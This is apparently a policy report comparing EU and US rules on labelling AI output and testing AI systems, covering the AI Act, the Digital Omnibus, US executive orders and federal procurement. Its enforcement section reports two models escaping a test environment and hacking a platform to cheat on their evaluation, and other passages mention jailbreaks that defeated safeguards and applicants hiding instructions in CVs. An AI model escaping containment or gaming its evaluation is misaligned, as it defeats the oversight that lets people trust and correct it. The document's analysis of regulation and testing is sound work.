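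An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Systems with a listed use, such as a program that ranks job applicants, are *stand-alone* high-risk systems. *Product-embedded* systems belong to products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. They are high-risk if they serve as a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment.

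When the European Commission drafted the AI Act, it expected 85% of AI systems to face no requirements, according to its FAQ on the law.

### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. The process described in the European Commission's *Article 9* has four steps, which a company with a hiring tool might carry out like this:

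1. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The tool might, for instance, mark down applicants who took years off to raise children.
2. It estimates how serious the risks are, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, such as an employer choosing managers with a tool built for warehouse jobs.
3. It adds what it learns once the tool is on sale, for example from complaints.
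4. It takes measures against the risks until those that remain are acceptable.

The Act doesn't define "acceptable", so the provider makes the first judgment. The process covers only risks that better design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

The provider must test the system before selling it, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has fixed beforehand. This prevents the provider from waiting until after the test to pick the metrics on which its system looks best. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but one reasonable reading is a minimum score that the system must reach with a stated level of confidence.

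Suppose the company decides that its tool must find at least 70% of qualified applicants, with 95% confidence. It runs the tool on 2,000 old applications, in which experienced recruiters have judged 400 people to be qualified, and the tool shortlists 300 of the 400. The measured share *p* is 75%, and the typical random error in a sample of *n* people is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.75 × 0.25/400) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

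Subtracting 1.645 times this error, the usual margin for 95% confidence in a minimum, gives a lower limit of about 71%, so the tool passes. If the test had included only 40 qualified applicants and the tool had found 30, the share would still be 75%, but the lower limit would be about 64% and the tool would fail. Providers therefore have a reason to run large tests.

### What a hiring tool's provider must declare and mark

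The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no minimum figure. The legislators left benchmarks and methods of measurement for later, and the Commission is to encourage others to develop them. The Commission's *Recital 74* adds only that the level should reflect the system's purpose and the state of the art. Providers must declare the accuracy level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use.

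The accuracy a provider reports depends on the metric. Suppose the hiring tool also shortlisted 80 unqualified people in the test. Together with the 100 qualified people it missed, that makes 180 mistakes on 2,000 applications, so the tool was right 91% of the time. A program that rejected everybody would have been right 80% of the time. The 91% figure also does not show that the tool rejected a quarter of the qualified applicants. Article 15 does not say which of these figures the provider must declare.

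For this tool, the provider's work under Article 15 would include the following:

- It measures accuracy and declares the result, with the metrics, to the employers who buy the tool.
- It tests whether the ranking stays the same when a CV arrives in another file format or lists the same jobs in a different order.
- If the tool keeps learning after its sale, the provider guards against feedback loops. Recruiters tend to interview the people the tool ranks highly, so a tool that learns from their hiring decisions may only confirm its own earlier preferences.
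- It tests whether applicants can raise their scores by hiding instructions in white text, and whether outsiders can tamper with the training data.

*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists evidence that a provider could keep, such as accuracy results, stress tests, simulated break-ins and an alert for when performance drops.

Article 50 requires much less of the same company. If the tool produces only scores, the company probably has nothing to mark. Any letters the tool writes to applicants need a machine-readable mark, and anyone it interviews by chat must be told that they are dealing with AI.

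An applicant cannot learn from the mark on a rejection letter whether the tool often rejects qualified people. The applicant could learn this from the Article 15 declaration, but may never see it. The declaration appears in the instructions for use, which are meant for the deployer, here the employer, according to the consolidated text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

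### Seven of eight areas without an outside assessor

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Some assessments involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to test and certify products. Under *Article 43* of the Act, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess their own systems without a notified body. The exception is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition.

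Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the rules for self-assessment. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design and development process matches that documentation. The company with the hiring tool would choose the metric, set the threshold, run the test and judge the result.

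Self-assessment requires more than documentation alone, because the provider must run the tests and risks a fine if it does not. But the buyer has only the provider's claims to rely on until an authority investigates. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

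Even for biometrics, the need for outside assessment depends on *harmonised standards*. These are European technical standards, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply once the EU has officially cited them. A biometrics provider that fully applies such standards may choose self-assessment. One that has no standards to apply must go to a notified body, unless the Commission has issued its own specifications. A complete set of standards could therefore reduce outside checking, since no stand-alone system would then automatically need it.

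AI systems built into products go through the product's existing assessment procedure. A notified body that examines a medical device, for example, also examines the AI in it. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess itself if it has followed all the relevant standards. To use that option, the manufacturer must also have followed standards or official specifications for the AI requirements.

### No check of a chatbot's individual answers

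The Act does not require anyone to check that a chatbot's individual answers are true. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 does not apply to it. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong notice period for ending a lease, Article 50 requires the provider to mark the answer as AI-generated but not to check the notice period.

Article 15 does not require output checks for high-risk systems either, so nobody has to establish whether the hiring tool was right about a particular applicant. The Act does require human oversight of these systems, so a recruiter may catch some mistakes, but how many will depend on how closely the recruiter looks.

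### Evaluating the most capable models

A *general-purpose AI model* can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning that the models' capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. It presumes that a model above a certain threshold has such capabilities, and the Commission can change that threshold.

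*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but according to the European Commission, providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

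These are assurance rules, but they cover safety more than correctness. A model that often gets historical dates wrong probably poses no systemic risk, whereas one that helps an amateur attack a power grid is a concern under Article 55 because its answers are right.

Providers can demonstrate compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, dates from July 2025 and is separate from the code on marking. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter agree to write down in advance how they will assess and limit risks, and to send the AI Office a report on each new model. They must also consider what a model could do as an *agent*, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. A company that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

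In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that they could also monitor a model's risks after release by analysing how people use it and how it behaves, as Uuk reports. At the same meeting, the AI Office said that companies could invoke "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. Under these clauses, a company may consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already released unsafe ones. If companies used them more freely, one careless developer could lower the standard for everyone.

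### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers: it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct problems or withdraw the model, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The maximum fine is the same as for a missing watermark.

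The power to evaluate a model matters most for assurance because it lets the regulator repeat a company's tests or run its own. An incident in July showed why that might be useful. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls it the first documented case of its kind. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

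The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he had seen the earlier, more cooperative approach firsthand. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

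Asking questions is the mildest of the Commission's powers, and it relies on the companies for the answers. Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, objected to this reliance in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk also describes. They wrote that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Their objection is sound, because an authority that has the right to evaluate a model but lacks the staff to do so can in practice only require documentation.

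### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them.

In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would give them part of what they asked for. According to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and those for product-embedded systems after twelve months. Without that confirmation, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for product-embedded ones. Providers of generative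 systems already on the market would have until 2 February 2027 to mark their output.

The member states negotiated through the Council of the EU. By early March 2026, 21 of the 27 had sent in comments and drafting suggestions, which the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces where the institutions disagreed:

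| Issue | Commission | Council | Parliament | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Depends on standards, with final deadlines | Fixed dates | Fixed dates | Fixed dates |
| Extra time to mark output of existing systems | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months |

The fixed dates are the same as the Commission's final deadlines, so companies gained certainty without having to comply any sooner. Under the original proposal, the duties could have started earlier. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 2 December 2026, stand-alone systems would have had to comply from 2 June 2027.

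Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking output, systems new to the market from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
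| Marking output, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk duties, product-embedded systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Evaluation of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |

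The difference between the marking duty and the high-risk duties is larger than the table shows. The marking duty also covers older systems, after a four-month wait. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells even one copy of its hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the delay extends it to stand-alone products that reach the market during the extra 16 months.

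In December 2026, a company whose hiring tool writes rejection letters must mark those letters as AI-generated, but the AI Act does not yet require the company to measure how often the tool rejects qualified people. It may never require this for the current version of the tool.

The Omnibus also changed what the high-risk rules will cover. The new definition of a safety component excludes AI that only assists users or makes a product more efficient, unless its failure would endanger people or property. AI in machinery will no longer fall directly under the Act's high-risk requirements. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also lift individual duties where other product laws already provide equal protection. But the Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power to inspect and fine.

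### Whether work on labels caused the delay

The EU started its labelling rules more or less on time and postponed a large part of its testing rules. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but so could other causes.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give two official reasons for the delay: standards, official specifications and guidance were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The recitals do not mention the work on Article 50 as a cause, and neither does the European Commission's explanation of its proposal or Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which names technical standards as a major difficulty that contributed to the extension.

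Member states were supposed to name a single contact point for market surveillance by 2 August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing. National authorities' slow progress cannot explain why the EU treated the two kinds of rule differently, because they are also mainly responsible for enforcing the marking duty. The lack of standards is a better explanation.

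CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, are writing the harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to finish by the end of April 2025, but the standards were still late when the Omnibus became law in July 2026. The Omnibus adds to their work by requiring the Commission to ask them for combined standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law.

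The order of events makes it hard to blame the delay on the work on labelling AI output. Work on the marking code began in September 2025, months after the standards had missed their deadline. The Commission proposed the delay in November, and the first draft of the marking code came out in December. Committees of the standards bodies also did most of the writing on the standards, while six independent experts under the AI Office did most of it on the code. Some companies may have sent the same specialists to both, but there is no published evidence that this held up the standards.

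Competition for staff is more plausible inside the Commission, which had to produce guidance on both subjects. It published its guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026. Its guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were planned for February, but its FAQ still listed them as in preparation in April, and the Omnibus gives late guidance as one reason for the delay. Officials may have put off the high-risk guidelines to finish those on Article 50, but no staffing record, internal paper or statement by an official has come to light that shows this. The dates would also fit the simpler explanation that high-risk systems are harder to write about, since the rules for them range from face recognition to exam grading, while the Article 50 guidelines cover four transparency duties.

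The duties on general-purpose models are evidence against the idea that labelling crowded out assurance. They are assurance rules, and they are supervised by the AI Office, which also organised the marking code. Enforcement began on schedule, and the first requests for information went out three weeks later. If labelling had used up the office's capacity, these duties would have been obvious ones to postpone, especially since the companies' open letter had asked for a pause.

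This comparison also suggests that the delay resulted from the type of supporting document the duties relied on, rather than from whether they concerned provenance or assurance. Marking and model evaluation both started with the help of a code of practice, which the AI Office could organise itself. The marking code took about nine months. The high-risk duties depended on harmonised standards, which require agreement among many national bodies and had already taken more than three years. Three sets of duties are too few to prove this explanation, but it fits all three, whereas crowding out does not explain why model evaluation started on time.

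Starting on time does not show that the AI Office has tested models thoroughly. Stan puts the unit responsible for the new powers at 36 people, and the Omnibus says the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Some of the people who organised the marking code might otherwise have helped to evaluate models, but nobody has published how many worked on the code or what they would have done instead.

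The negotiations offer little sign that labels weakened political support for testing. Parliament wanted companies to start marking sooner than the Commission had proposed, and it accepted the latest start for the high-risk duties. It did not need to trade early labels for late tests to win the Council's agreement, because the Council also wanted fixed dates for the high-risk duties. The companies that asked for a pause in July 2025 cited the complexity of the rules and the competitiveness of European industry, and did not offer watermarks as a substitute for testing.

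## US executive orders from 2023 to 2026

President Donald Trump revoked the US federal government's main AI policy on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The policy was an *executive order*, a president's instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue an executive order, or revoke a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress, whereas the EU needed a new law and eight months of negotiation to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. An executive order can bind private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power.

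### Labels and tests in Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which was later cancelled. The order (Federal Register, 2023) presents testing and labelling as parts of one goal, safe and secure AI. Sections 4.1 and 4.2 cover testing, and Section 4.5 covers the provenance of synthetic content, meaning content that algorithms have generated or significantly changed. The last column below gives the latest date the order allowed for each step.

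| Step | Who had to act | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on tools to trace, label and detect synthetic content | Commerce Department | 240 days | 26 June 2024 |
| Guidance on those tools | Commerce Department | 180 more days | 23 December 2024 |
| Guidance on labelling the government's own content | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | 180 more days | 21 June 2025 |
| Possible change to federal purchasing rules | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | Only had to consider it | None |
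| Duty on AI developers to report on their largest models | Commerce Department | 90 days | 28 January 2024 |
| Guidelines for safe development and red-teaming | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| Plan for testing tools and testbeds | Energy Department | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |

None of the provenance steps bound private companies, so a firm that sold an image generator could ignore Section 4.5. Federal agencies would have waited up to 600 days for instructions on labelling their own content.

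The testing provisions did bind companies. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. Wilfully refusing to supply such information can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The threat of prison matters more, since $10,000 is trivial for a large AI company.

The duty covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training. A company with 25,000 of them would reach the general threshold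 in

10²⁶ / (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Few companies could afford to train a model above the threshold in 2023. Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about a fifth of it. The rule was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Developers had to describe their training plans, their protection of the model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the results of *red-teaming*, or adversarial testing. Until NIST wrote its guidelines, they had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, software attacks, influence over real or virtual events, and the model copying itself.

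The order's binding requirements concerned assurance, but they only made companies disclose the evidence they had. Companies did not have to run those four tests, so a developer that had run none could truthfully report that it had no results. Section 4.2 also did not require officials to repeat any tests.

### What the order had delivered by January 2025

The reporting duty took effect first. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun requiring reports from developers. In September the department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

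NIST worked on both the origin of AI output and its correctness and safety. On 29 April 2024, it published first drafts of a report on synthetic content and a risk profile for generative AI. The synthetic content draft was open for comment until 2 June and was meant to inform the Commerce Department's report to the White House, according to NIST's progress page *Synthetic Content* (2023, later updated).

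The final version, NIST AI 100-4, came out in November 2024 and imposes no requirements. It surveys watermarks, metadata, detectors and ways to test them, and finds that no single technique is enough. It also contains the warning, mentioned earlier, about undeserved trust in pictures that pass every technical check.

NIST published its final risk profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024, the day it was due. The profile lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", or stating falsehoods with confidence, and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them. Its recommendations are voluntary and include pre-deployment testing and provenance tracking. On the same day, NIST released a first draft of AI 800-1, which covers managing the misuse of powerful models. That document had reached only a second draft when the order was revoked.

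The AI Safety Institute, which the order does not mention, did the most substantial assurance work. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST shortly after Biden signed the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the public could use them, and published the results.

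The two institutes tested Claude's biological knowledge, its hacking and software development abilities, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and these worked in most cases. An outside body produced this finding, although a company might have reported the same thing itself.

The compulsory rule had thus produced paperwork, whereas the government had run its own tests under voluntary agreements. The revocation ended the reporting duty and stopped the provenance work five months before OMB's labelling guidance was due. That guidance was the first step that might have led to any content being labelled. NIST's publications stayed available, and the agreements with the two companies did not depend on the order.

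### Revocation and the Action Plan

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI (Federal Register, 2025). It also gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The order doesn't mention watermarks or safety tests, so it favored neither kind of rule.

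The order also called for an action plan within 180 days, which the White House published in July 2025. On assurance, the plan recommended that NIST publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems, that the government invest in testbeds, and that federal experts examine the most capable models for national security risks. It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risk.

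The plan's main item on synthetic media dealt with fake evidence in court, a much narrower subject than Section 4.5 had covered. It suggested turning a NIST programme that evaluates deepfake detectors into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. This was meant to help establish where a recording came from, but it relied on a system test, in this case of the detector. The plan did not revive general work on labelling government content, although Trump signed an order on the same day about the neutrality of the AI models that agencies buy.

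The plan consisted of recommendations, so it could not replace the lost reporting duty. A developer that crossed the 10²⁶ threshold in August 2025 no longer had to report anything to the Commerce Department under Biden's order, including its red team's findings.

### State laws and "truthful outputs"

Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, instructed the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify burdensome state laws, including any that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" or force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Under the order, states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

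The phrase about truthful outputs was aimed mainly at rules against discrimination. The order gave Colorado's law as an example and said it could push a model to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It therefore directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when such state laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

The argument has some force for factual questions, since a chatbot's answers would get worse if a state made it misreport crime statistics, but it is much weaker for predictions. Suppose a hiring tool learns from a company that has mostly promoted men, and gives a woman a low score. The score may accurately predict whether that company would promote her and still be a poor measure of whether she can do the job. Whether correcting the score makes it less truthful depends on which of the two it is supposed to measure. The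 order doesn't specify this, or require anyone to test whether the original output was true.

The phrase is a poor description of a duty to watermark, because a text watermark that works as intended affects the choice of words but not the facts. The order's other objection applies more to visible labels, because they make companies say something and the First Amendment limits what a government can compel people to say. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

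An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself, so the result depends on Congress and the courts. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law is closer to an assurance rule than to a provenance rule because it concerns how a system treats people rather than where its output came from.

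### Classified tests of hacking ability

Testing returned to federal policy on 2 June 2026, this time with a focus on hacking. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), the administration had argued for months about whether the danger that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks justified more government involvement. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains the outcome, which works as follows:

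1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on falls into this class.
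4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the two sides choose together.

Every step in the order is voluntary for developers. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a draft included a request for 90 days of access.

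*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the 2026 order as a reversal. The order did reverse the administration's tone, and it may lead to more government testing than Biden's 2023 order required. But it is legally weaker because it requires nothing of companies, whereas Biden's order compelled them to hand over test results.

The voluntary AI testing framework was ready by its deadline in early August, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House published neither the document nor the metrics, and did not say when companies would start to use the framework. The White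 House had still not released it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could tune a model to questions it had seen, and a list of realistic attacks could help criminals. But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. The public also cannot tell how a company qualifies as a trusted partner.

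The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. But they depend on the agencies whose work they would check, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The federation also proposes publishing the criteria for trusted partners, which would reveal nothing about the test questions and is harder to argue against.

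Executive Order 14409 has no provision on watermarks, labels or synthetic content. It also has little to do with correctness, because a model that is excellent at breaking into computers can still give a tenant the wrong notice period. Its closest provision to an output check is a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies find software flaws and confirm that they are real before distributing patches. As AI models report more flaws, more of this checking is needed to separate real flaws from false alarms.

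### The federal testing centre

The AI Safety Institute had changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations of models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and malicious behaviour.

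An early example was the centre's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. The centre tested these and several American models on 19 benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming and security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The centre also has the job of promoting American AI, which is a reason to want others to repeat the comparison, and they can attempt it because DeepSeek's weights are public.

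By November 2026 outsiders had less information about the centre's work. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It was now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff, though formally part of the Commerce Department, had begun to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Unpublished tests can still help officials decide what to do about a model, but hospitals and banks that want to use the model learn nothing from them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the White House has influenced a result.

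None of the four executive orders lets the centre demand access to a model. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the centre. NIST's director is only consulted, while the NSA, the Treasury and CISA run the classified process. The centre's access to unreleased models therefore depends on agreements that developers can decline to sign.

NIST has separately begun to measure how well models perform. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. If developers have never seen the test questions, they cannot train a model to answer them, so a good score is better evidence of ability. The evaluation is closer to testing correctness than anything in the June order, but NIST offers it as a service and does not require developers to use it.

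### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the audits include external ones and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

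An external audit could go further than the 2023 reporting duty, under which the government relied on tests that companies chose and ran themselves. How much further depends on whether auditors can choose their own tests and publish bad results without the company's consent. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

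On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its four leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence official and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so its creation did not change labelling or testing duties.

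Another order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits. It kept the existing legal definition for now, so the scope of federal AI rules did not change.

### Whether either kind of rule gained from the other's loss

If labels had been taking staff or political attention away from tests, testing should have gained once the labelling work stopped. The orders and the plan give the following sequence:

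| Measure | Provenance | Assurance | Duty on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, October 2023 | Report, then guidance on labels | Guidelines, testbeds, developers' reports | To report, including test results |
| Order 14179, January 2025 | Review of earlier work | Review of earlier work | None |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Evaluation of deepfake detectors for courts | Evaluations and testbeds | None |
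| Order 14365, December 2025 | Opposition to some state disclosure rules | Opposition to state rules said to alter truthful outputs | None |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | Nothing | Classified tests of hacking ability | None |

Labelling and testing lost presidential backing on the same day, which would be surprising if they had been rivals. The Trump administration objected to Biden's policy as a whole. Testing gained new backing in June 2026, more than 16 months after work on the labelling guidance ended. Judging by the dates alone, this might look like a delayed recovery.

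NIST had done most of the federal work on synthetic content, but the NSA, the Treasury and CISA lead the new tests, so people freed from writing about watermarks at NIST cannot explain the new programme. The concern about cyberattacks that A&O Shearman describes explains it much better, and that concern would probably have arisen even without Section 4.5.

If the two kinds of work competed anywhere, it was most likely at NIST in 2024, because one small agency was writing both sets of documents and the AI Safety Institute worked on both synthetic content and model tests. NIST published the final risk profile in July and the final report on synthetic content in November, so if either slowed the other, the labelling work seems to have been the one delayed. No public staffing record shows how many people moved between the two, so a smaller effect in either direction remains possible.

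Ending compulsory test reports did not strengthen provenance regulation either. This may be because companies were already building watermarks to meet EU and California rules, which left the federal government less to do. A simpler possible explanation is that nobody in the administration had treated labels as a national security issue, as they had hacking.

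## US federal purchasing rules for AI

An executive order can seldom bind private companies, but the federal government can use its contracts to require watermarks, tests or paperwork from companies that want to sell AI to agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, has set such conditions in three memoranda. These memoranda bind the agencies, and a company has duties only under the contract it signs.

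A September 2024 memorandum on federal AI purchasing required both watermarks and tests. Its replacement, from April 2025, dropped the watermark requirement. A further memorandum in December 2025 required chatbots to give truthful and neutral answers.

### Watermarks and tests in the 2024 memorandum

OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, was the Biden administration's guidance on buying AI. It implemented a different part of Executive Order 14110 from the one that called for labelling guidance, which OMB never issued. It did not apply to the intelligence agencies, to national security systems or to common commercial products with minor AI features, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

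The watermark term covered "general use enterprise-wide" generative AI, which means general-purpose tools that an agency buys for several of its offices without knowing how each will use them. A chatbot that also makes pictures is one example. The vendor had to ensure that people could identify realistic audio, images and video as AI output, trace them to the specific model and find other information about their history. It could use watermarks, signed metadata or another technique. The term did not cover text, such as a chatbot's letter to a veteran.

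The testing terms covered AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as a program that helps decide benefit claims. The contract had to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For an independent evaluation, the agency had to use data that it had defined itself and that resembled the cases the system would handle in use. Where practicable, the vendor was not to see these data, which are then called *held-out test data*.

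Suppose a chatbot for benefit claimants answers 80% of new questions correctly, but its developer trained it on 300 of the 500 questions in a public benchmark. It will probably get those 300 right, along with 160 of the other 200, and score 92%. On 500 questions that the agency wrote and kept private, it will score about 80%. An agency that relied on the public score would expect 40 wrong answers to every 500 new questions but get about 100.

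An agency could also let the vendor run the tests. The vendor then had to supply enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable.

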